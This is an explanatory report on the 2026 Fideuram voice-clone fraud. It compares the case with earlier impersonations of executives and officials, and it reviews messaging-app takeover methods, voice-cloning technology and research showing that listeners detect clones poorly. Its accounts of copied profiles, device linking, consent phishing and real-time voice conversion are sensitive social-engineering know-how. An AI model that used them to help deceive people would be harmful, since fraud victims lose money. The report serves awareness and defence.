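# The €95 million Fideuram voice-clone fraud compared with earlier deepfake impersonations of executives and officials

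## What happened at Fideuram in February 2026

In February 2026 fraudsters got Fideuram, an Italian private bank, to send about €95 million to accounts abroad. They messaged its chairman on WhatsApp, posing as the head of the parent company, phoned him in what seemed to be the voice of a lawyer he knew, and followed up with forged emails. The Milan daily Corriere della Sera broke the story on 25 September 2026. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) followed the same day, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter and converting the sum to $108 million.

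Fideuram is a private bank that manages money for wealthy clients. It belongs to Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) describes Fideuram as the leader of the Italian private-banking market, with about €450 billion under management. Paolo Molesini was Fideuram's chairman at the time, and Carlo Messina is Intesa's chief executive, so a request from Messina would have come from the head of the group that owns Molesini's bank.

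This type of fraud predates the AI used in the Fideuram case. In an executive-impersonation scam, often called CEO fraud, someone poses as a senior person to get a company to authorise a payment. Police usually classify such scams as business email compromise, a wider category that covers any payment fraud using false or hijacked business messages, with or without AI. Spoofing means falsifying the apparent sender of a message, email or call. Account takeover means gaining control of a person's real messaging or email account, so that an impostor's messages come from the person's genuine address.

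A deepfake is audio, an image or video made with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. A voice clone is synthetic speech built from recordings of a particular person to sound like them. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) says that cloning a voice is not very hard when the person has a public profile, because interviews, conference talks and company videos supply the recordings, and the software can then produce any sentence the user wants.

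Il Post calls the sequence of events at Fideuram typical of CEO fraud, which it defines as criminals posing as an executive to persuade an employee. The case was less typical in one respect, because the person they persuaded was the bank's chairman.

Fideuram transferred €95 million in total before it discovered the fraud. After returns and freezes, about €36 million is missing, based on Reuters' figures.

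### The message, the call and the emails

Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), the fullest retelling of Corriere's story, begins with a WhatsApp message to Molesini that seemed to come from Messina. The sender wrote that Intesa cared about a financial operation abroad and would lose it unless several transfers went out urgently. For technical reasons, the money had to pass through Fideuram's treasury, the department that handles a bank's own cash, according to the sender. In Il Post's version, the sender alluded to technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly.

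Intesa is much larger than Fideuram, so a chairman who received such a request might wonder why the parent needed its subsidiary's cash. The fraudsters used that excuse to explain the need before Molesini had to ask, and to explain why Messina would be writing to him instead of someone on Intesa's own staff. The urgency gave Molesini a reason not to wait.

Il Post thinks the fraudsters' request for close to €100 million would not have looked odd either, because such a sum is normal for an operation of this sort and well within the means of a bank that manages €450 billion. That €450 billion is money Fideuram manages for its clients, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. It would be better to compare the request with what the bank's treasury held, or with the largest payment it usually made on one person's word, but neither Il Post nor il Giornale gives those figures.

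None of these accounts quotes the message or reports whether Molesini wrote back. Most describe a single message, but Il Post sometimes refers to more than one. Reuters and Il Post date the message only to February.

Molesini then received a phone call from someone who seemed to be Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the Italian arm of the international law firm A&O Shearman. Il Post writes that the caller offered to act as the intermediary in the operation, and Reuters reports that he confirmed the instruction. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and, according to il Giornale, recognised the voice as his. The real Nastasi had no part in the fraud and did not know it was happening.

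A lawyer was a sensible person to impersonate because companies commonly use outside counsel in cross-border deals, and counsel commonly passes on the parties' names and account details. More importantly, the call must have felt to Molesini like a second opinion, since two people from different organisations were now telling him compatible things through different channels. But the fraudsters had initiated both contacts. Calling Messina or Nastasi at a number already on file would have given him an independent check, but none of these accounts mentions such a call before the money left.

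Il Giornale writes that the emails were made to look in every respect like the law firm's own, and that they named the companies and foreign accounts that were to receive the money. This description suggests spoofing more than a takeover of the firm's real mailboxes, though the newspaper gives no technical details.

The fraudsters relied on trust between senior people in the same group, and faked three channels of communication convincingly enough that each one backed up the others. Il Giornale notes that nobody had to break into a computer system.

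### The transfers and the alarm

Molesini, Fideuram's chairman, personally asked the finance director to start the transfers, and the finance director carried them out. Reuters reported that Molesini told the finance department to arrange a series of payments to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong. Of these reports, only the one in Forbes Italia says how quickly the money was sent, giving a figure of about €95 million within a few hours. None gives the number of transfers or the size of each.

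In each of these versions, the finance director has no contact with the fraudsters. He received an order from the bank's real chairman, Molesini, presumably in the ordinary way. The impersonation deceived only Molesini, and every instruction below him in the chain was genuine. Checking who gave the payment order would therefore not have helped at that stage. Someone would have had to check Molesini's reason for giving it.

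Il Giornale credits Fideuram's internal controls with detecting the fraud. According to Reuters, the bank soon noticed that something was wrong with the payments and warned other banks and authorities in several countries. It did so early enough for more than half of the money to be recovered. Neither outlet reported what looked irregular, who noticed it or how many hours had passed, so it is unclear whether a control caught the problem late or someone simply phoned Messina.

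The stolen money belonged to the bank, although some headlines describe the fraud as if Molesini had lost his own savings. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026), published a day after the first reports, says the €95 million came from Fideuram's coffers. The fraudsters had asked for treasury funds from the start. None of the reports mentions a loss to clients.

### Where the story comes from

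Il Giornale, Il Post, Forbes Italia and Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e voce replicata con Ia* (2026) all reported the story on 25 September, but they all credit Corriere and mostly repeat its account, so their agreement adds little evidence. Il Post attributes the main steps to Corriere's reconstruction and describes them in the conditional, which Italian journalists use for claims they have not established themselves: Molesini "would have" received a message, and the fraudsters "would have" reproduced a voice.

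Reuters is the only account here with its own sources. Its two sources confirmed the message in Messina's name, the call in a lawyer's voice, the order to the finance department and the main destinations of the money. But Reuters credits Corriere with the first report and does not say whether its sources are different people from Corriere's. Reuters does not mention forged emails or a technical excuse for using Fideuram's treasury, and it does not name the lawyer. In these accounts, those details come only from Corriere.

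Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment to Reuters. Neither Reuters nor the accounts based on Corriere's reporting quote Molesini, Messina, Nastasi, a prosecutor or the judge.

In May 2026 a Milan judge, Sonia Mancini, signed a decree of preventive seizure, an order that freezes assets before any trial, against money in a Portuguese bank. Zazoom's *Una telefonata dall’ad di Intesa* (2026), an aggregator's page that carries the opening of a report by the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano, describes the decree as five pages long and as setting out the whole affair. The judge found the prosecutors' case good enough to freeze millions of euros, which supports the claim that a large fraud took place and that some of the money went through Portugal. The decree is weaker support for the details of who said what to Molesini, because a seizure decree comes early in a case and mostly reflects what the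 prosecutors have put before the judge.

The fraud, the investigation and the Portuguese seizure seem well established. An official statement from March also confirms Molesini's departure. Two press investigations, both based on anonymous sources, describe the message, the call and the order to the finance department. Only one reports the emails and the wording of the excuse.

### Whose voice it was, and how anyone knows

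According to most accounts, the fraudsters cloned only the lawyer's voice. In the reports by Reuters, il Giornale, Il Post, Sky TG24 and Forbes Italia, they impersonated Messina only in written messages to Molesini. Headlines are sometimes less clear about this. According to the subheading of Reuters' story on the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, the fraudsters used AI voice cloning to impersonate both the chief executive and a lawyer, but the article itself mentions a cloned voice only for the lawyer.

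One newspaper, Il Fatto Quotidiano, does differ. Its *Voce falsa dell'AD di Intesa con l'IA* ("False voice of Intesa's CEO with AI", 2026) says in its summary that an AI-cloned voice impersonated Intesa's chief executive. The opening paragraph, which Zazoom reproduces, describes a voice on a WhatsApp call that seemed real even in its manner of speaking.

An editor in a hurry may have merged a message from Messina and a call from Nastasi into one call from Messina. But Il Fatto refers to the seizure decree, so its account could be closer to the documents than those of the newspapers that were rewriting Corriere. Its summary also mentions cloned voices in the plural, which would fit a version in which the fraudsters imitated both men.

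The claim that the fraudsters cloned the lawyer's voice is still better supported. Reuters' sources identified the voice as his, and Corriere's version includes details that a garbled report would be unlikely to contain, such as the name of the firm and the fact that the two men knew each other. The fraudsters may also have cloned Messina's voice, but only one newspaper has reported this.

This difference affects how the case compares with others. If Il Fatto is right, Molesini obeyed a chief executive whose voice he believed he had heard. In the majority version, he acted on a text message in a chief executive's name because someone using a clone of another familiar voice vouched for it, so the fraudsters did not need to imitate the chief executive's voice.

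Neither Reuters nor the accounts that follow Corriere cite forensic evidence that the fraudsters used AI. They mention no recording of the call, laboratory analysis, software found on a suspect's computer or named investigator explaining how the fraudsters produced the voice. Il Giornale writes that the use of AI came to light afterwards, without saying who established it or how. Reuters attributes the claim that AI was used to its sources.

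The accounts support a narrower claim, that Molesini heard a voice he took for Nastasi's and that Nastasi had not called. The use of a voice clone is an inference, because a good human mimic on the phone might also fool an acquaintance who was expecting to hear from a lawyer. The inference is reasonable because cloning is easily available, the managing partner of a large firm has probably spoken in public, and Milan prosecutors are working on two other bank frauds in which, according to il Giornale, voice cloning is again central. But proof may never appear, because phone calls are not usually recorded, and without a recording experts have nothing to examine.

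It is also unclear whether the fraudsters used a cloned voice to read out a prepared script or converted a live speaker's voice into that of the person being impersonated, which would have allowed a conversation. None of the accounts gives the length of the call or reports whether Molesini asked questions and got answers. If he did, the fraudsters needed somebody on the line who could talk plausibly about the deal, and that person's preparation would have mattered as much as the quality of the voice.

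### The resignation and the investigation

Molesini left the chairmanship on 12 March 2026, within weeks of the fraud. The official statement gave personal reasons, and Reuters notes that Fideuram did not explain further at the time. Most of the September reports mention the resignation alongside the fraud, but none quotes anyone who says that one led to the other. Reuters' sources say neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation. Il Giornale adds that, as far as is known, the bank has taken no action against him.

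The criminal case began when the lawyer Guido Alleva filed a complaint for the bank. Two Milan prosecutors, Alfonso Serritiello and Barbara Benzi, are handling the case, and a third, Eugenio Fusco, coordinates their work. They worked with magistrates in Lisbon through Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between national prosecutors, to find the money in the Portuguese bank, and Mancini's decree then froze that money. They have also sent formal requests for help to several other countries. All this was well under way by May, four months before the first press report.

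The prosecutors have one suspect. The reports agree on that and on little else about him:

- Sky TG24, on the morning of 25 September, had only a foreign name, which appears in the decree and which, it warned, might belong to a fictitious identity.
- Reuters has a foreign national living outside Europe, under investigation for computer fraud. That comes from one of its two sources.
- Zazoom's *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all’ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026), which carries the opening of a report by the news site Open, has a 48-year-old Israeli citizen under investigation for aggravated fraud and impersonation, together with persons unknown. Il Giornale gives the same age and nationality on 26 September, and Il Fatto adds that he is an IT specialist.

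In Italian law, computer fraud broadly means tampering with a computer system or its data, while ordinary fraud means deceiving a person into a loss. Of the suspected offences, aggravated fraud and impersonation fit the press accounts much better than computer fraud, since nobody seems to have broken into anything. Open's report also draws on the decree, so its version is probably preferable, and Reuters' source may have been speaking loosely.

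Sky TG24's warning still applies after the later reports. A suspect's age and nationality don't show that the police have met him, because both could come from documents used to open an account, and those can be false or stolen. Open's report links the man to the case through almost €4 million, converted into cryptocurrency, that allegedly ended up with him. Neither that passage nor the reports in Reuters and il Giornale link him to the WhatsApp message or the phone call. He may have helped to plan the fraud, or he may only have received part of the proceeds.

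As of 26 September, prosecutors were still looking for the rest of the group, according to il Giornale. Neither il Giornale nor Reuters reported an arrest or a charge. Investigators had not linked the case to the two other Milan bank frauds.

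## Messages and caller numbers that seem to come from a senior person

The Fideuram fraud began with a WhatsApp message that Molesini believed came from Messina, and WhatsApp gave him very little help in judging whether it did. To open an account, a user enters a code that WhatsApp sends to their phone number. This shows that they can receive messages at that number, but WhatsApp does not check who an ordinary user is. Users also choose the name and photo that other people see, and anyone can copy a chief executive's portrait from the company's website.

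Signal, a similar app popular with officials and journalists, also registers accounts by phone number. But users can hide their numbers, so a recipient may see only a name the sender typed in.

A phone number is still useful evidence if the recipient already has it. A message from Messina's real account would normally appear under the name Molesini had saved for him, below their earlier messages. A message from an unknown number opens a new conversation, with a name and photo supplied by the sender.

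Both apps use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can read it. This doesn't verify who the sender is, and it protects a fraudster's messages as well. That probably helps the fraudster a little, because a bank's security staff can scan the chairman's work email for forgeries but usually can't see his WhatsApp messages.

### Copied profiles, stolen accounts and false numbers

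The easiest way to pose as someone on a messaging app is to open a new account with that person's name and photo. Impostors tried this in 2024, posing as the heads of the carmaker Ferrari and the advertising group WPP. The account's phone number need not be traceable to anyone. The FBI warned in May 2025 that criminals were using software to generate phone numbers that are not tied to a particular phone or subscriber.

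WhatsApp and Signal calculate a security code, a long string of digits, from the encryption keys of the two people in a conversation (Signal calls it a safety number). If the two compare their screens in person and the digits match, they know they are connected to each other's accounts. This check can in principle expose a copied profile, but it requires contact with the real person, and someone who has reached the real Messina can ask him whether he sent the message.

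Account takeover is more convincing, because the messages come from the right number and appear in the right conversation. The FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describe two methods in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a joint warning from March. In the first, Russian intelligence officers posed as the app's support service and asked for the target's verification code and PIN, which they used to take over the account and lock the owner out. In the second, they got the target to click a link or scan a QR code that connected the attacker's device to the account, much as people connect their own laptops. The owner and the attacker then both had access.

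The Russians reached thousands of accounts without having to break any app's encryption. Dutch government employees were among the victims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*, which cites the Netherlands' two intelligence services. By June the attackers were also asking for backup recovery keys, which unlock a user's stored messages. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) warns that a stolen key keeps working until the victim generates a new one, even if the victim opens a new account with the same number.

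The main safeguard against takeover is a PIN that the app requires before it will register the number on another phone. It stops a thief who has only intercepted the code, for instance by persuading a phone company to move the number to a new SIM card. It doesn't help if the owner reveals the PIN, which is why the Russians asked for it. Owners can find an intruder's device in the list of linked devices in the app's settings. After a full takeover, the owner's contacts may get a notice that the security code has changed, but the same notice can appear when a colleague buys a new phone, and most people have learned to ignore it.

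On ordinary phone calls, the caller's side supplies the number that appears on the screen, and phone networks have traditionally passed it on without checking it. A PIN or security code does not prevent this, so the networks have to block false numbers. In 2025 Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, began requiring operators to block calls from abroad that falsely display an Italian number, first for landline numbers and later that year for mobile numbers. The rule does not cover WhatsApp calls or calls that start in Italy.

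Someone who hangs up and dials the number on the screen will reach the real office if a fraudster spoofed that office's number, but will reach the fraudster if the fraudster used a new WhatsApp account.

### How the message to Molesini may have worked

None of the published accounts establishes which method the fraudsters used against Fideuram. Reuters refers only to what appeared to be a WhatsApp message from Messina. Il Post mentions spoofing as a usual part of CEO fraud but does not report that it was used in this case.

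The closest indication of how the fraudsters posed as Carlo Messina on WhatsApp comes from Zazoom's *Finto WhatsApp di Carlo Messina e voce clonata dall' IA* (2026), which summarises an article from the newspaper Gazzetta del Sud. It refers to a fake WhatsApp account, which would mean a new account with a copied profile. However, an aggregator's summary is weak evidence, and it may use "fake account" loosely to mean "fake message".

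A copied profile is still the best guess. If the fraudsters had taken over Messina's account, he would have lost access to it, and as chief executive of Italy's largest bank he would probably have raised the alarm. If they had only linked a device to it, he could have seen their messages to Molesini on his own phone. Il Giornale's remark that nobody had to break into a computer system also fits a copied profile, but it doesn't rule out a takeover, because an attacker can trick an owner into handing over the codes.

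Molesini, the chairman of Fideuram, presumably had the group chief executive's number saved, so a message from a new account with a copied profile should have come from an unfamiliar number. Perhaps the sender explained the change, or Molesini relied on the photo and name. The reports don't cover this.

They also don't say what number appeared when the false Nastasi phoned. AGCOM's rules were in force by then, so a call from abroad showing a false Italian number should not have got through. A WhatsApp call would have avoided that block, and Il Fatto Quotidiano describes one.

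### The calls in the defence minister's name

A year earlier, in February 2025, fraudsters had phoned some of Italy's richest business people in the name of Guido Crosetto, the defence minister. D'Alessandro's *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme* (2025) lists the targets as the fashion designer Giorgio Armani, Prada's co-founder Patrizio Bertelli, the Beretta family of gunmakers and Massimo Moratti, an oilman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan. The Caprotti family, which owns the supermarket chain Esselunga, also filed a complaint, according to ANSA's *Esselunga join Moratti, Minervini, Beretta in Crosetto case* (2025).

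The calls seemed to come from government offices in Rome. Reuters' *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam that targeted business leaders* (2025) describes callers who posed as defence ministry officials and then passed the phone to a man they introduced as Crosetto. He asked for urgent help in freeing Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East and said the government could not be seen to be behind the payments.

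The journalists did not exist, but the story was easy to believe that month. Iran had held a real Italian journalist, Cecilia Sala, in Tehran's Evin prison for about three weeks, and the Italian government had secured her release in early January. A newspaper reader could well have imagined that the government was quietly trying to bring other hostages home.

The fraudsters wanted about €1 million from each target. D'Alessandro says the money was to go to an account in Hong Kong. Moratti sent almost that much in two payments, believing that the Bank of Italy would reimburse him. He is the only confirmed victim who paid, though prosecutors thought there might be others. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reports that the gang allegedly asked him for a second million. It also reports that prosecutors were investigating two Dutch nationals with bank accounts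 in the Netherlands, where police found and froze Moratti's money.

"It all seemed real. They were good," Moratti told the daily La Repubblica. Investigators put some weight on the supposed caller's authority. In a La Repubblica article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, they describe victims who feared an imaginary danger or mistakenly believed they "had to carry out an order from the Authority". A businessman does not have to obey a minister, but he may feel unable to refuse a request from the defence ministry about hostages.

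Crosetto described on X how he found out. A friend, "a big businessman", called to ask why the minister's secretary had phoned to ask for his mobile number. Crosetto checked with his staff, and nobody had made the call. Then an entrepreneur he did not know contacted him. The entrepreneur had already wired a large sum to an account given to him by a "General Giovanni Montalbano". Crosetto told him it was a scam and alerted the authorities.

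The friend avoided the fraud because he knew Crosetto well enough to call him about something trivial. The entrepreneur had no such connection and discovered the fraud only after paying. Molesini's case is harder to explain because he worked in Messina's group and knew Nastasi personally, so he had better ways of checking than most of the people the false Crosetto approached.

### Rubio and Wiles

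People who impersonated senior American officials in 2025 seem mostly to have wanted information and access. In mid-June, someone opened a Signal account with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used it to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) describes the account as newly created, so the impostor did not need to take over one of Rubio's. The display name looks like an official email address, but Signal does not check whether the user owns the address.

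The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the cable in which the State Department described the attempt to all its diplomatic posts. The impostor left voicemails on Signal for at least two of the five people and sent one a text message inviting them to talk there. Department officials thought the impostor was probably after "information or accounts", according to the same cable, quoted in KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*.

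The accounts of the cable don't report that the impersonator succeeded, and the only pretext they mention is a wish to talk. Capital Brief's *AI-generated Marco Rubio voice used to contact foreign ministers and officials* adds that the authorities did not know who was responsible and that the department told staff to warn their partners about fake accounts.

A few weeks before the Rubio messages, someone was impersonating Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. Senators, governors and business leaders received texts and calls in her name, and some heard a voice that sounded like hers. SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*, an Associated Press report, says the messages did not come from Wiles's number. The impostor's advantage was knowing whom to contact. Wiles told colleagues she believed someone had hacked her personal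 phone and contact list, because the impostor approached only prominent people on that list, as Collins and Treene report in *FBI probes efforts to impersonate one of Trump's most powerful advisers*.

Many recipients were sceptical, and some thought the messages did not sound like her. The White House first learned of the impostor when several of them contacted it to ask about the messages. Neither Collins and Treene nor SecurityWeek reports what the impostor wanted from the recipients.

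After the theft, FBI agents briefed congressional staff on protecting their devices, but Senator Ron Wyden complained to the bureau's director that it was not recommending stronger protections already built into most phones, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Such protections can keep a contact list from being stolen, but they do little for people whose details have already leaked.

In August 2026 Andy Burnham, who had been Britain's prime minister for less than a month, exchanged messages with an impostor he thought was Wiles, then grew suspicious and broke off contact. ABC7 Los Angeles' *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026) carries the Associated Press account, which is based on four unnamed officials who spoke to Politico. Burnham's spokesperson declined to comment.

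British diplomats at first feared that someone had hacked Wiles's phone again and raised the matter with the White House, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK Prime Minister Burnham messaged someone posing as top Donald Trump aide*. The White House replied that the incident had nothing to do with her devices. Burnham later insisted that the exchange had "zero consequence", according to Nerozzi's *Burnham: 'Zero consequence' from falling for Wiles impersonator* (2026). British ministers' phone numbers were appearing online around the same time, so an impostor may not have needed to hack anyone to reach Burnham.

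### The FBI's warnings

The FBI's May 2025 notice, published shortly before the Wiles story broke, covered texts and AI-generated voice messages sent in the names of senior US officials. The senders built rapport, then offered a link that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging platform. The malicious link could give them access to the target's accounts. They could then use those accounts to message the target's contacts, who would have more reason to trust a message from someone they knew.

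The FBI first dated this campaign to April 2025, but by December it had traced the activity back to at least 2023. Its *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) reports that the impostors posed as White House and cabinet officials, members of Congress and senior state government officials. They wrote to officials' relatives and personal acquaintances, among other targets. Most began with a text message and almost immediately asked to move to Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp.

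Once there, the impostors talked about a subject the target knew well, such as trade policy, or flattered the target by offering a meeting with the president or a possible seat on a company's board. They then made requests, such as for copies of passports, introductions to other people and money transfers to banks abroad. Some asked for an authentication code that would let them copy the target's contact list.

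That last request may be more important than it looks, because a contact list shows a fraudster who knows whom. The Fideuram fraudsters knew or guessed that Molesini would recognise Nastasi's voice, but no published account explains how. They could have learned of the connection from a stolen list, a conference programme, a news report about a deal or somebody who knew both men.

The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (September 2026) describes a newer technique. Impostors on a messaging app pose as officials, journalists or other public figures and send a link to what looks like a shared file. The link leads to a genuine permission page from the target's own email or cloud provider. Clicking "Allow" lets the attacker's application read and send email in the target's name. The attacker doesn't need the password, so changing it doesn't help.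 The target has to find the application in the account's security settings and remove it.

This technique would let a fraudster follow a false WhatsApp message with an email from a real mailbox, so an email from the right address is not good confirmation of a message on a phone. Nothing published suggests that the Fideuram fraudsters did this, and descriptions of their emails point to forgeries.

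In its 2025 notices, the FBI recommends looking for distorted hands in images and listening for odd word choices, but it concedes that AI-generated material is often difficult to identify. Its advice about contact details is more useful. When someone you know gets in touch from a new number or on a new platform, the FBI recommends checking the new details through a channel you have already confirmed. This works against a copied profile however good the photo is, and it doesn't require the recipient to notice anything wrong with the message.

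### The excuses compared

Moratti heard much the same story that Molesini read. In both, a powerful institution needed money abroad immediately, couldn't send it in its own name and turned to somebody it trusted. The false Crosetto's obstacle was political, because the Italian state could not appear to be paying a ransom, while the false Messina's was technical. Each obstacle explained why an institution far richer than the victim needed the victim's money.

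Both stories also made the payment feel temporary. Moratti expected the Bank of Italy to refund him. The press accounts mention no promise of repayment to Molesini, but he was sending a subsidiary's cash and thought its parent company had ordered the transfer, so he may have assumed that the group would settle the accounts later.

The biggest difference is secrecy. A ransom story makes asking questions feel dangerous, because a careless call might expose the operation and harm the hostages. None of the reports on Fideuram mentions a demand for secrecy, and Molesini brought in his finance director. A technical problem at Intesa was no reason to avoid phoning Messina's office. The fraudsters seem to have relied instead on urgency and the call from the false Nastasi.

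In the American cases, the impostors mostly offered opportunities, at least at first. They needed less of an excuse to avoid normal channels, because moving to Signal took the conversation off official phones and email, where an assistant or security team might have noticed it. The Fideuram fraudsters began on WhatsApp, so their conversation was outside official channels from the first message.

The number of targets may also have affected the results. The impersonators of Crosetto and Wiles approached many people, and both schemes were exposed when some of those people contacted the real person or their office. Molesini is the only person the Fideuram fraudsters are known to have messaged in Messina's name, so nobody else had reason to ask Messina about it.

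## Cloned voices on the phone

Molesini seems to have believed the WhatsApp message mainly because of the phone call from someone he took for the lawyer Paolo Nastasi. Whether he could have noticed something wrong depends on how good voice clones are and how well people judge a familiar voice over the phone.

### How a voice clone works

Voice-cloning software has two main parts. As *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains, an encoder turns recordings of a person into a compact numerical description of the voice. A decoder then produces new speech with those characteristics. It can read text aloud in the cloned voice, or it can take somebody else's speech and replace the voice while keeping the words, a technique called voice conversion.

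The numerical description is a long list of numbers that works roughly like map coordinates, so people who sound alike end up close together. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a 192-number description to match each of 220 speakers with the person who sounded most similar. The numbers describe the voice and mostly leave out the words spoken, so the software can generate new speech in that voice.

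Current systems learn from many speakers in advance, so they need only a sample of a new voice. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) puts the amount at a few seconds to a few minutes of audio. Barrington and her co-authors made each clone from a speaker's answers to two recording prompts. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues used about four minutes of audio per speaker. Both teams used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. One recorded conference talk by a law firm's managing partner would supply more than enough audio.

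### Live speech and phone sound

A fraudster who generates speech from text can prepare a voicemail in advance, and someone could have made the Signal voicemails in Marco Rubio's name that way. A conversation is harder because a person or chatbot has to write each reply while the other person waits. With live voice conversion, the fraudster talks and software changes the voice. The software has to collect a little speech before converting it, so the other person hears everything slightly late.

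That delay is now short, at least in research systems. *MeanVC* (2025) describes a system that collects speech in 160-millisecond chunks and processes each in about 52 milliseconds on a single processor core, for a total delay of 212 milliseconds. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of 77 milliseconds. *Zero-VC* (2026) reports 20 milliseconds, but that includes only the speech the method has to collect before it can start, not the computing time. The phone network adds its own delay, but a fifth of a second would probably still pass for the ordinary lag of a mobile or internet call.

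The phone line also helps the fraudster by removing part of the sound. Landlines and older mobile networks carry frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, while 4G and 5G calls can carry about 50 to 7,000, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about a commercial detector. The clips that Lavan's team played to listeners kept frequencies up to about 11,000 hertz. The upper frequencies lost on a call hold much of the hiss in sounds like "s" and "f", along with fine detail in the breath, so the listener can't hear flaws there.

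Compression then discards more detail and adds faint distortions. A listener can blame a slightly metallic voice on the connection, since real people also sound metallic on bad lines. Researchers have measured the effect of compression mainly on detection software, which becomes less accurate. People probably also get worse at detecting cloned voices, because they lose the same frequencies, but the main listening experiments used clean recordings.

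### How well listeners do

Barrington and colleagues recruited 604 people online for two tasks. In one, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the voice in the other, the median listener answered "same" for 83% of the pairs. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11%.

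So a clone was a little less convincing than the real person, but far more convincing than a soundalike. This result is the most relevant to fraud, because Molesini had no particular reason to wonder whether the voice was synthetic and only had to decide whether it was Nastasi's.

The other 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. On average they correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. One listener in five did no better than guessing on the clones.

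Lavan and colleagues found that listeners were even worse at telling the difference. In one experiment, 50 listeners in the UK heard 40 real voices and clones of the same 40 people. They labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment with 50 listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%.

Percentages like these can mislead, because a listener who answers "human" to everything will be right about every real voice. Psychologists therefore use d-prime. They convert the share of real voices that listeners call human and the share of synthetic voices that listeners call human into positions on the bell curve, then subtract the second position from the first. Zero means listeners can't tell the two apart, and shares of 62% and 58% give a d-prime of about 0.1. Lavan's team also tested AI voices that didn't imitate anyone.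 Listeners did much better on those, with an average d-prime of 1.3 in the first experiment that used them.

The clones also made people doubt real voices. Listeners called 81% of the real recordings human when they were presented alongside generic synthetic voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when they were presented alongside clones.

Lavan's team had removed breaths, background noise and hesitations from all the clips, which probably made the task harder. Barrington's team left them in, and every listener correctly judged six of the recordings, all of real people, with mouth clicks, "ums" and background noise. These sounds may explain why Barrington's listeners beat chance by a modest margin while Lavan's barely did. But Barrington's team found no general link between background noise and accuracy, and advises listeners to ignore it because any call can be noisy.

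Lavan's team ran its tests in October 2024, so the Fideuram fraudsters had access to software more than a year newer.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, early 2026) came closer to real scams by using four scam scripts, about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize. Synthetic voices and human speakers each read the scripts both calmly and urgently. The 22 American listeners classified the 16 clips correctly only 37.5% of the time. This figure can't be fairly compared with the 50% expected from guessing, because listeners could answer "unsure", which counted as wrong. Their d-prime is a better summary. It was close to zero, meaning they could barely tell the synthetic voices from the human ones.

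The researchers wrote the same "uhs" and pauses into the scripts for both the human and synthetic voices, and listeners repeatedly took them as signs of a human speaker. For two of the synthetic clips that most people called human, half the listeners said they were "very confident" of their answer. Nine of the 22 listeners had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes, and they got 9.6 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

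These results are hard to reconcile with Lavan's, because the scam study used generic synthetic voices, the type Lavan's listeners could usually pick out. The scam study used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so its scores may reflect the peculiarities of those four. It is useful mainly as evidence about which cues people rely on.

Practice may not help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not improve their answers. Fake voices also don't seem to make people uneasy. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, the 172 participants' confidence in their judgments averaged 3.79 for real voices and 3.80 for synthetic ones.

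### Voices the listener knows

The listeners in Barrington's and Lavan's experiments were judging strangers' voices, whereas Molesini knew Nastasi. That could in principle have helped him, since he could compare the voice with his memory of Nastasi's. People identify familiar human voices more accurately than unfamiliar ones, although they still make mistakes, according to the research reviewed in *Talker identification under adverse auditory conditions*. But recognising a voice also reminds the listener of what they know about its owner, including how far to trust them.

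The best evidence that acquaintances hear something strangers miss is *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (2025), in which Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated real and cloned samples of their own voice and their friend's, and 47 strangers also rated these voices. The strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the real recordings. The friends rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same, and they gave higher ratings to clones they thought were good likenesses.

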